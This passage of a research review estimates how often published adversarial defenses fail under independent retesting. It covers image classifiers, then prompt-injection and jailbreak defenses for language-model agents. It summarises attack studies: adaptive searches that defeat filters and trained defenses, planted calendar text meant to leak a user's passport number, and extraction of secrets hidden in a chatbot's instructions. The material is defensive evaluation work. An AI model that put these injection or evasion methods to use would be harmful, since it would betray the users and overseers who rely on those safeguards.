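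The claim held up partly because it was modest. At 44% robust accuracy, an attacker still succeeds on more than half of the test images. Making the network robust also reduced its accuracy on ordinary images to 87%, compared with 95% for a normally trained classifier on the same list.

### Proofs and their limits

Certified defenses come with a proof that no allowed change can alter the label. The one-pixel classifier from the discussion of gradient masking is right as long as its confidence, 1.6 − 2*x*, is at least 50%. If the pixel value *x* is 0.50 and the attacker may change it by up to 0.04, *x* stays between 0.46 and 0.54, and the confidence stays between 52% and 68%. This proves, without running any attacks, that no allowed change can alter the label. If the limit were 0.08, the confidence could fall to 44%, and the proof would fail.

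One way to certify a real network is to carry such ranges through it layer by layer. The calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, so a proof can fail for an image that no attack could make the network misclassify. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound.

When designers train a network with the proof in mind, its provable accuracy and its accuracy under attack can nearly match. One certified CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench list has 32.24% provable accuracy and 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of less than half a point. An MNIST model trained by the same method has a provable accuracy of 93.32%. Its designers had also reported 96.38% under their own attacks, but AutoAttack lowered that to 93.96%. So even designers who could prove a level of robustness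 overestimated it when they relied on attacks. The retest did not affect the proven figure, because no attack can reduce accuracy below it.

The price is accuracy. The certified CIFAR-10 model labels only 44.73% of *unaltered* images correctly.

A proof also covers only the changes in its threat model. A guarantee against changes of up to 8 steps per pixel does not cover rotating the picture, shifting its colors or putting a sticker on the object, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within the limit. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues call robustness to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score on their ranking does not guarantee safety in real use.

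### A public ranking

RobustBench, a leaderboard that opened in 2020, made retesting routine. To be listed, designers must have a public paper and hand over the trained model, and the maintainers then run AutoAttack on it themselves. The maintainers also publish the test as free software, so designers can run it on a new model with a few lines of code.

Three kinds of classifier are not eligible:

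- those whose slope is zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs
- those that behave randomly, so that the same image can get different labels
- those that solve an optimization problem for each image as it arrives

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues excluded these defenses because standard attacks tend to stall on them, and because those without a proof have mostly hindered attacks without adding much robustness. The exclusions make the scores more trustworthy, but they also remove many of the defenses most likely to fail, so the list is a poor guide to how often defenses fail in general.

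The model in first place in April 2026 came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first that June. It has 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 93.68% accuracy on ordinary images. It was also adversarially trained, using 300 million computer-generated pictures. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the list at this limit all date from 2018 to 2024. Either nobody has beaten the leading models since then, or designers have lost interest in submitting.

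Bartoldson and colleagues expected progress to be slow. They trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data and fitted curves to the results, which level off at about 90% robust accuracy. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. In a small study, people labeled only about 90% of a sample of the attacked images correctly, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like its original label. On those images, the classifier's "mistake" may be a reasonable label. The usual limit therefore allows slightly too much change to the image, and a perfect score isn't a sensible goal.

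### What a fixed test gets wrong

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, went further and called the test unrealistically strong. AutoAttack changes each image as much as the limit allows, which leaves detectable traces. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a simple detector that examines an image's frequencies caught every AutoAttack image, but missed 43% and 53% of the images from two attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model. Lorenz and colleagues worry that such a harsh benchmark will discourage defenses that would be useful in practice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, used gentler attacks for a related reason. AutoAttack cut nearly every ordinary model's score to below 10%, which left little to compare.

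The detection result is weaker evidence than it seems, because AutoAttack was not set up to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2017 that most detectors do little against an attacker who knows about them.

A more serious worry is that designers will build defenses that withstand AutoAttack but no other attacks. If they try many variants and keep the one with the best AutoAttack score, they may unintentionally select for whatever makes AutoAttack fail. Their published figure will then match the leaderboard's, but both will overstate the defense's robustness.

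MeanSparse seems to be a mild case. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (*MeanSparse*, 2024) took adversarially trained networks and added a step that replaces any internal value close to its average with that average. They tried a range of thresholds for "close" and kept the one that gave the best measured robustness without hurting ordinary accuracy. On the leading CIFAR-10 model, this raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, a new record.

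The added step has zero slope around the average, much like the rounding that masked gradients in earlier defenses. Amini and colleagues mention the zero slope as an obstacle to training. Later testers ignored the step when they calculated the slope, as Athalye and colleagues had done in 2018, and the defense lost its record. A third defense in the table added a layer based on differential equations. Testers attacked it by reusing adversarial examples built on the underlying model.

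| Addition to an existing model | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Differential-equation layer | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

RobustBench shows the same pattern for MeanSparse on CIFAR-100, a version of the collection with 100 categories. Its accuracy under attack fell from the claimed 44.78% to 42.25% on retesting, below the original model's 42.66%. None of these shortfalls is material, but on CIFAR-10 MeanSparse had claimed to improve on the leading model by only 1.6 points, so a shortfall of 2.2 points eliminated the gain.

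AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness by a larger margin. It cut a k-winners-take-all model's accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues got it down to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times. The tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues had brought a different network with the same defense almost to zero. Square Attack, a black-box attack, had beaten the white-box ones, which is a familiar sign that an evaluation may be overestimating robustness. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the other three attacks achieved.

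Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", and a defense that fails it needs no further study. For defenses that pass, the RobustBench maintainers invite adaptive attacks and list AutoAttack's accuracy figure alongside the lowest that anyone has found. In April 2026 the two figures differed by more than one point for only four of the 98 models. This suggests that AutoAttack is fairly reliable for the kinds of classifier that RobustBench accepts, although the list doesn't record how many of the other 94 models anyone has seriously tried to break.

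## Language-model defenses retested by other researchers

Language models have no counterpart to AutoAttack. An attack program can change a pixel slightly and measure the effect, but changing one word can alter a model's answer completely or not at all, so gradient-based attacks work poorly on text. Researchers who retest a language-model defense have to design the attack for that defense, as the early image researchers did. Other language models, or people, do much of the searching for attacks that work.

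### Twelve defenses built on four ideas

Nasr and colleagues released the broadest of these retests in October 2025. The fourteen researchers include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with one another and need defenses like the ones tested for their own products. The team presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

They picked twelve recent defenses to cover a wide range of techniques, which fall into four families:

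- Prompting defenses add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks off untrusted material, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and RPO adds a protective passage that a program has tuned against known jailbreaks.
- Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model further on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate models that check text and block whatever looks like an attack.
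- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign that the text has taken over. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, planted text probably caused it.

The team left out designs that lock in an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text, because the team's attacks were bound to fail against them in most test cases. The finding that all twelve defenses failed therefore applies only to the four families above.

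The team tested eight of the twelve defenses on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent uses tools such as email and chat and encounters text planted to redirect it. They used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. For each combination, a search program proposed a text, observed the agent's response and revised the text, up to 800 times. The table compares the results with those of the single standard attack that comes with AgentDojo. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the test of MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

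| Defense | Standard attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

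MetaSecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate of 2%. For most of the twelve defenses, the designers' figure was close to zero.

The team tested the other four defenses using the designers' own procedures. Its attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about how the defense worked and in 95% with it.

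The standard attack is so weak that a defense can score well against it without doing anything. The attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no defense, so anything added to that model would also score 0%. On MetaSecAlign, Spotlighting held the attack's success rate to 1%, but the rate without Spotlighting was already only 5%. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the rate by only two percentage points. Much of the apparent robustness came from the underlying model, as it did with several of the image defenses that Croce and colleagues retested in 2022.

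Some defenses remained partly effective against the adaptive attack. On Gemini, PIGuard stopped 29% of the attacks, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded in 75% of cases without a defense, and still succeeded in 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard, 56% with Model Armor and 75% with PromptGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that a longer search would succeed against GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not run one.

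### What people found that the program missed

The same team held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed text for an agent to encounter and watched how it reacted. Nobody told them which model they faced or whether a defense was in place. Participants beat all 40 challenges.

The team could compare people with the search program in 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. An automated retest alone would therefore have missed the successful attacks people found in nine scenarios. The comparison somewhat favors people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

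A challenge counted as beaten if one person succeeded once. On one Gemini model, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% with it. The challenge still counted as beaten, but MELON had made the average submission much less likely to work. These rates are hard to interpret, though, because participants put different amounts of effort into different challenges. For example, on another Gemini model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defense and 23.8% succeeded against PromptGuard, though the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

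### Eight defenses on small agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result some months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight common defenses on two agents built from small open models, planting instructions in 100 cases, half of them aimed at stealing data. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defense. The attacks succeeded against every defense in more than 50% of cases.

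These figures are evidence that the defenses can fail, but they don't measure how much protection was left. With no defense, plain planted instructions succeeded only 9% of the time on the sturdier agent. An attack that succeeds more than 50% of the time against a defended agent is clearly much stronger than plain instructions, so the fair comparison would be the same attack on an undefended agent.

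Two of the defenses allow a better comparison because Zhan and colleagues tried optimized attacks on each, some designed with the defense in mind and some not. One defense is a filter that blocks gibberish-like text, and the other paraphrases incoming text before the agent sees it.

| Defense and agent | Attack ignores the defense | Attack takes it into account |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish filter, Vicuna agent | 24% | 76% |
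| Gibberish filter, Llama agent | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna agent | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama agent | 8% | 54% |

Adapting the attack raised its success rate by 26 to 52 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues tested each defense alone, on models far weaker than those in commercial use, and did not measure how much the defenses reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues also tested Protect AI's filter and prompt sandwiching, so the two studies together cover fewer than twenty distinct defenses.

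### Google's test of Gemini

Google DeepMind tested its own model in stages, so readers can see how misleading the first stage was. In the main scenario of *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a calendar invitation contains planted text meant to make the agent pass on the user's passport number. A single text had to work across many conversations the attacker hadn't seen, which is harder than the task Nasr and colleagues set, where the search fitted a new text to each case. Attacks on Gemini 2.0 without defenses still succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting, and the researchers put the cost of a highly successful attack at under $10.

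Shi and colleagues then added eight defenses, one at a time, and attacked each with three search programs, for 24 pairings. They first tried a static attack, reusing texts that the programs had developed against the undefended model, and then an adaptive one, running the programs with the defense in place. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 pairings and worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect a problem related to gradient masking, in which the defense gives the search program a poor signal to follow. A failed adaptive attack, like a failed static one, can therefore make a defense look stronger than it is, so testers need to try both.

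The most effective defense was a plain warning, placed after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded against it 10.8% of the time. However, the warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues think it probably suits their simple scenario better than more complex ones.

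Google trained Gemini 2.5 on a large set of successful attacks. The team then tried 1,799 prompts containing attack texts developed against Gemini 2.0, which had worked 92% of the time on the old model but worked only 18% of the time on the new one. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. When they ran the search programs against Gemini 2.5 itself, the strongest program succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario, down from 99.8% for Gemini 2.0, and 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario, down from 100%.

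The training helped a good deal in one scenario and hardly at all in the other, at least against an attacker who picks the best tool. Averaged over both scenarios and all three programs, attack success fell from about 89% to 42%. Adding the warning lowered the calendar figure to 6.2%, but the warning alone had already lowered it to 10.8% on the older model, which lacked the new training.

This was a company's test of its own product, and it published a 94.6% failure rate.

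### Retests in 2026

JBShield detects jailbreaks by reading a model's internal activity. It looks for one signal of harmful content and another of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only when both are strong enough. Its designers reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings, including against an attack they had modified to weaken the first signal. In May 2026, Derya and Sunar's *Revisiting JBShield* presented a better-fitted attack that got past the detector 46.2% of the time on average, and 53.4% at best. Against the full system, which also intervenes in the model's processing, the success rate was 30.7%.

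The JBShield designers had tried an adaptive attack, but it was too weak, the same kind of mistake many image researchers made before 2020. Derya and Sunar also propose a replacement detector, and report that their own best adaptive attack on it succeeds only 7% of the time and takes 13 times as much computation. Like JBShield's 0% before it was retested, the 7% figure comes only from the team that proposed the defense.

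Other retests from 2026 also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones, but the increases were smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which also introduces a defense, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several existing defenses. With a small Qwen model, the most successful fixed attack on each defense worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. With a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded in at most 50% of cases, compared with 71%, 89% and 96% in the table above.

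Results also vary between benchmarks, so how much protection a defense seems to offer depends on which one is used. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a separate set of retests by Jia and colleagues. StruQ failed almost completely in those retests, as it did in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Attacks on SecAlign, another defense that works by training, succeeded 88% of the time on one benchmark and 46% on another, both far above the near-zero rates its designers had reported.

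Two 2026 surveys explain why these numbers should not be averaged. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models. Like Chouldechova and colleagues, they found that jailbreak success depends on how testers measure it, and they declined to calculate a pooled rate. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran 13 attacks and 5 defenses through a common set of measurements, such as whether an attack works repeatedly and on more than one model. Their conclusions often contradicted what attack success rate alone would have suggested. They also found that studies of defenses were far fewer and less varied than studies of attacks.

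### Why the original tests misled

Four weaknesses recur in the designers' tests, and the retests give some idea of how much each can matter.

Fixed attack sets are the most common problem. Many designers train or tune a defense on published attacks and then test it on similar ones, so a good score mostly shows that the defense has learned those attacks. Adversarial training for image classifiers avoided this by generating new attacks throughout training, but StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers learned from examples their designers had prepared with simple rules and some optimization. Nasr and colleagues say that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. The drop from 92% to 18% on Gemini 2.5 shows how much test scores can overstate a defense's strength, even when the developer is trying to prevent this.

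Small search budgets are a separate problem, because a test can be adaptive and still stop too early. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had an attacking program try to extract them, ten attempts per round. After 25 rounds, no defended chatbot had given up all three. With more time, all five of the single defenses that relied on a language model did:

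| Defense | Round in which all three secrets leaked |
|---|---|
| Screening of user input | 39 |
| Added security rules | 49 |
| Markers around user input | 84 |
| Ranking of instructions by priority | 247 |
| Security rules repeated at the end | 277 |

The scores stayed near zero for most of each run and then jumped in a single round, so a tester who stopped in round 200 would have had no reason to think the last two defenses were about to fail. Stronger models also fail more often when attackers have more queries. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but 66% at the largest budget.

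Designers who do search for attacks can still get misleading results if they take the search method unchanged from earlier work. For example, the best-known automated attack on language models tends to produce gibberish, so a filter built to catch gibberish will do well against it. An attacker who knows about the filter will look for text that reads normally.

The fourth weakness is unreliable automatic grading. Tests produce too many responses for people to read, so testers use a program to decide which attacks succeeded. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, first used a grader that searched for stock refusal phrases and treated most other answers as harmful. It gave attack success rates of 16.8% for an older version of Llama and 40.8% for a newer one. The newer version looked much less safe because the grader recognized only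 straight apostrophes, and that version often wrote its refusals with curly ones. A second grader, a language model that judged the content of each answer, gave rates of 17.2% and 18.4%, though nobody had yet properly checked that grader against human judgment either.

Grading errors can make a defense look weaker or stronger than it is. The bug in Niloy and Rahaman's grader made a model look less safe than it was. The attack program that Nasr and colleagues used against StruQ sometimes raised its score without achieving what the attacker wanted, so the team checked all its attacks by hand. Deep and colleagues found no leaks in 15,000 attacks on chatbots with an output filter, which blocks any reply containing text from the secret instructions. However, their grader also checked only for exact copies of a secret or of a passage from the instructions. A reply that gave away a secret in altered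 form could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The result shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies, but it is weaker evidence that the filter protects secrets in general.

### Attackers with less time

Critics can fairly object that few real attackers resemble the ones in these studies. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power and gave their search program access to a filter's confidence scores. Someone who plants text on a web page may never learn how another person's AI agent responded to it. Most misuse presumably comes from people who copy an attack from the internet and give up if it fails, so a defense that stops them has some value.

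Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to learn whether a defense works, not how many resources it takes to break, and that security researchers normally assume a capable attacker. They agree that filters are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks, which makes filters a useful but limited part of a larger system.

Their data support the objection for only some of the defenses. The standard AgentDojo attack is a reasonable stand-in for what a casual attacker would copy. PIGuard and MELON cut its success rate on Gemini from 30% to 0%, but they also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Protect AI halved the success rate. PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly changed it, so on this test they offered little protection even against casual attackers.

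The adaptive attacks didn't need enormous resources either. Among the searches that succeeded against Gemini, the median number of attempts was 13 with no defense and between 14 and 46 with one. Tripling the number of attempts does little to deter an attacker who can automate them, and anyone can practice on their own copy of a public product before targeting somebody else.

### Defenses that limit what an agent can do

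The most promising results come from designs that limit what the model can do when planted text fools it. CaMeL, the best-known example, plans the steps of a task from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. If the user asks for a summary of today's emails, the plan has no step for sending email, and an instruction hidden in an email can't add one. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its origin and who may see it, and ordinary software checks the labels before every action.

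According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported no successful injections on AgentDojo within their threat model. The agent completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% without the defense. These results are self-reported and come from a fixed set of attacks, the kind of evidence that proved unreliable for the other families of defenses. Nasr and colleagues, five of whom had helped create CaMeL, left it and other designs out of their retest. Still, there is better reason to believe this claim than the others, because the protection comes from rules in ordinary software and does not depend on a model recognizing an attack.

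Like the guarantees for certified image classifiers, CaMeL's guarantee covers only what its threat model includes. CaMeL does not stop planted text from making a summary misleading, because no forbidden action takes place. Its designers also demonstrated two indirect ways information could still leak. Many useful tasks require an agent to act on what it reads, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one. CaMeL then has to ask the user for approval, and users who see many such requests may stop reading them.

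Progent, a related design, checks each action against rules about what the agent may do. Narisetty and colleagues retested it in June 2026 on an agent built from a small open model. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Their adaptive attack targeted Progent's only language-model component, which writes and updates the rules, and succeeded 2.6% of the time.

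Progent therefore withstood the attack, but the test was mild. It used a single hand-written attack, and the changes meant to get past Progent may have made the text less persuasive to the agent. One of the three simulated workplaces provided no evidence about Progent, because the undefended agent never followed the planted text there. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and required about 15 times as many calls to the model. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools on this principle, so they had an interest in seeing it succeed, but they call the result preliminary and list most of these limits themselves.

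Layering weaker defenses may also achieve more than the results for single defenses suggest. Deep and colleagues, whose company sells software for testing such systems, conclude that every defense relying on the model eventually broke. But they also tested all their defenses except the output filter together. Of 5,000 attacks on that combination, 23 extracted something, and the worst score was too low for any of the three secrets to have appeared in full. This was one run against one attacking program, and neither this combination nor CaMeL has yet been tested by anything like the 500 people who attacked the defenses in the competition.

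## Estimating the base rate

The retests so far support failure rates from 16% to 100%, depending on which defenses the testers chose and what they counted as a failure.

| Study | Which defenses | What counts as failure | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | All ten detectors in the first seven papers | Informed attacker gets past it | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Athalye and colleagues | Every unproven white-box claim at one 2018 conference | Circumvented, fully or partly | 7 of 9 | 78% |
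| Tramèr and colleagues | One per idea, from three conferences | Circumvented | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Common prompt-injection defenses | Attack succeeds over 50% of the time | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Varied language-model defenses | Attack succeeds over 70% of the time | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| These five sets pooled | | Mixed | 50 of 52 | 96% |
| Pooled, each defense once | | Mixed | 48 of 50 | 96% |
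| Croce and Hein, no random component | Recent models they could obtain | Any shortfall | 48 of 49 | 98% |
| | | Over 10 points | 13 of 49 | 27% |
| | | Over 30 points | 8 of 49 | 16% |
| Croce and Hein, random component | Recent models they could obtain | Any shortfall | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| | | Over 10 points | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Croce and colleagues | Varied test-time defenses | Any shortfall | 9 of 9 | 100% |
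| | | Over 10 points | 5 of 9 | 56% |

### What the counts depend on

The failure rate depends most on how failure is defined. When Croce and Hein ran one test on 49 models, the rate was 98%, 27% or 16%, depending on how large a shortfall counted as failure. Counting any shortfall would also change the 2018 conference result. One of the two defenses that held, the standard form of adversarial training, fell 3 points short under AutoAttack two years later, so at least eight of those nine claims were too high.

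The failure rate also depends on what a defense's results are compared with. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested eleven defenses on one kind of web agent and ten on another. Adaptive attacks compromised the agents about 92% of the time on average, and no defense held the rate below 69%. Most readers would count that as 21 failures out of 21. A reviewer who counted only defenses that did much worse against adaptive attacks than ordinary ones would report a failure rate of 19%. Most of the defenses had already let through at least 87% of the ordinary attacks, so adapting the attack raised its success rate by more than 10 percentage points in only four of the 21 cases. The table omits this study because it compares adaptive attacks with ordinary attacks, not with the designers' own claims.

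The failure rate also depends on which defenses are chosen for testing. The 2018 conference set is the best guide here because the team included every defense that met its rule. The rule excluded two defenses at the conference that came with proofs and one that claimed to resist only black-box attackers. If all three were sound, the failure rate for the whole conference was 7 of 12, or 58%.

Some defenses appear in more than one study. Two are in both language-model sets, and counting each of them once changes 50 of 52 to 48 of 50. For the AutoAttack set, Croce and Hein's main results list 46 of their 49 models individually, and 11 of the 46 have a material shortfall. Five of the 46 come from papers whose defenses other teams had attacked by hand. Without those five, 8 of 41 models (20%) have a material shortfall.

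Some of the 30 papers contributed several of the 46 models, which gives those papers extra weight. Counted by paper, nine of the 30 (30%) had at least one model with a material shortfall. Without the papers that other teams had covered, the rate is 26%. These corrections all leave the figure close to the original 27%.

### From a count to an estimate

Nine defenses are a small sample. If the true failure rate were 60%, a team testing nine defenses would still see seven or more fail about 23% of the time. The beta-binomial model is a standard way to work out which true rates are plausible given a count like this.

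We start by assuming that every value of the unknown failure rate *p* from 0 to 100% is equally plausible (a uniform prior). For a given *p*, the probability of seven failures and two survivals is proportional to *p*⁷(1 − *p*)². Because the prior is uniform, this expression also gives the relative plausibility of each value of *p* given the data. The resulting curve is a Beta(8, 3) distribution, where 8 is the number of failures plus one and 3 is the number of survivals plus one.

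The mean of the curve is 8/(8 + 3), or 73%. This is slightly below the observed 78% because the uniform prior in effect adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary survival. A prior that adds half of each gives 75%, so the choice between these two priors hardly matters.

The width of the curve matters more. The 95% interval for Beta(8, 3) runs from 44% to 93%. To check this, note that the chance that *p* is below *x* equals the chance of eight or more heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *x*. That chance is 2.5% when *x* is 44% and 97.5% when *x* is 93%. The most carefully chosen set in the record is therefore compatible with anything from fewer than half to nearly all of such defenses failing.

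The model can also predict several results at once. If *p* were known to be exactly 73%, the next five defenses would all fail with a probability of 20%. Allowing for uncertainty about *p* raises this to 26%:

8/11 × 9/12 × 10/13 × 11/14 × 12/15 = 0.26

Each failure makes a high value of *p* more plausible, so the next failure becomes more likely.

Even when all thirteen defenses fail, some doubt remains about the true failure rate. The same method gives a mean of 14/15, or 93%. A more traditional calculation gives a lower bound of 79%, the rate at which all thirteen would fail about one time in twenty (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). So about a fifth of defenses like these could still be sound.

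Applied to larger sets, the method gives much narrower intervals:

| Count | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 9, one conference | 73% | 44% to 93% |
| 48 of 50, pooled | 94% | 87% to 99% |
| 13 of 49, over 10 points | 27% | 16% to 40% |

The last two intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the difference. They come from tests of different kinds of defense, against different attacks, using different definitions. Each interval is also calculated as if the defenses were independent random draws from a single population, which is a poor description of how they entered the record.

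### Chosen targets and unpublished attacks

Attackers may pick defenses that look weak. If they are *k* times as likely to choose a defense that will fail as one that will hold, the odds of failure among the chosen defenses are *k* times the odds among all defenses. In the pooled record the odds of failure are 48 to 2, or 24 to 1, so the odds among all defenses would be 24/*k* to 1.

| Preference for defenses that will fail (*k*) | Failure rate among all defenses |
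|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 96% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 7 | 77% |
| 24 | 50% |

If attackers were seven times as likely to choose a defense that would fail as one that would hold, correcting for this would lower the pooled figure to about that of the 2018 conference. Correcting it to 50% would require attackers to have predicted failure extremely well before starting work. But two of the five pooled teams chose defenses by date or conference, and the 2020 team was surprised that one of its targets was weak. Strong selection therefore seems unlikely, though moderate selection is quite possible, especially in the two language-model sets.

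Matching the 27% from the standard test would take a preference of about 66 to 1, which is implausible, so selection can't explain most of that gap.

Unpublished results could distort the record too, because a researcher who spends a month failing to break a defense has little to publish. The pooled rate would fall to 75% if attackers had tried and failed to break 14 more defenses without reporting it, and to 50% if they had failed on 46. Nobody knows how many such failures went unreported, but Tramèr and colleagues say they published all their results.

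Some successful attacks also go unpublished. The field doesn't usually regard breaking one more defense as a research contribution, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark that has AI agents attack image-classifier defenses. Attack papers tend to present eight or more broken defenses at once. The unpublished results therefore include both successful and failed attacks, and it isn't clear which are more common.

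*AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for agent defenses, gives a rare published example of attacks that mostly failed. Its hand-designed adaptive attack succeeded 2.1% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1. The paper concludes that attacks on the newest models lag behind defenses. But the automated search by Nasr and colleagues had already beaten GPT-5 Mini, with no defense added, in 75% of cases on a different benchmark. A weak attack probably explains the low rates in *AgentDyn* at least as much as strong models do. If most unpublished attack failures are like this one, it would be a mistake to count each of them as a defense that held.

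### Defenses that fail together

The pooled record covers 50 different defenses but contains much less information than 50 independent cases would, because most of it comes from two small groups of researchers. Carlini co-wrote four of the five studies, and those four account for 44 of the 52 defenses before duplicates are removed. Croce and Hein worked on both of the other retests in the table.

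Anyone can still verify these breaks by running the adversarial examples. But the record measures how often defenses fail when some of the most skilled attackers in the field spend time on them, and a less experienced attacker would break fewer. These researchers may also prefer similar targets, and pooling their studies doesn't correct for that.

The defenses are also related. All seven that failed in the 2018 study relied on gradient masking, so in a sense researchers defeated them all with one discovery. Tramèr and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing only one defense per idea, but later found that some of the thirteen could fail in similar ways.

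Survey statisticians have a simple correction for samples that come in clusters. If each study covers *m* defenses, and the correlation between the fates of two defenses in the same study is ρ, then *n* defenses carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

A ρ of 0 means the defenses' results are independent, and a ρ of 1 means all the defenses in a study have the same result. Nobody has measured ρ for these studies. If we guess that it is 0.3, and the 50 defenses come in groups of about ten, the formula gives an effective sample size of 50/3.7, or between 13 and 14. Thirteen failures in fourteen give a 95% interval from 68% to 98%, compared with 87% to 99% if all 50 were independent. The central estimate remains high after the correction, but a true failure rate of 70% becomes plausible.

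### The untested majority

Most published defenses have never had an independent test. To build their benchmark, Carlini, Rando and colleagues went through nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted over ten years to the main public archive for machine-learning research. A program narrowed these to about 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model picked out 1,652 that might propose defenses. The researchers then discarded papers without public code and checked the rest by hand, which left 211 that definitely described defenses and were reasonably different from one another.

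They also counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective. If every untested defense is sound, the failure rate is about 30 in 211, or 14%. Dividing by all 1,652 candidates instead gives 2%, but some of those papers aren't about defenses. If every untested defense is faulty, the rate is close to 100%. We can't narrow this range without some assumption about the untested defenses.

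The low end is very hard to believe, though. In the three hand-made sets from 2017 to 2020, 30 of 32 defenses failed. If the 211 papers contained only about thirty faulty defenses, attackers would have had to find all thirty while picking just two of the roughly 180 sound ones. They would have had to be about ninety times as likely to pick a faulty defense as a sound one, even though they often chose by date or conference.

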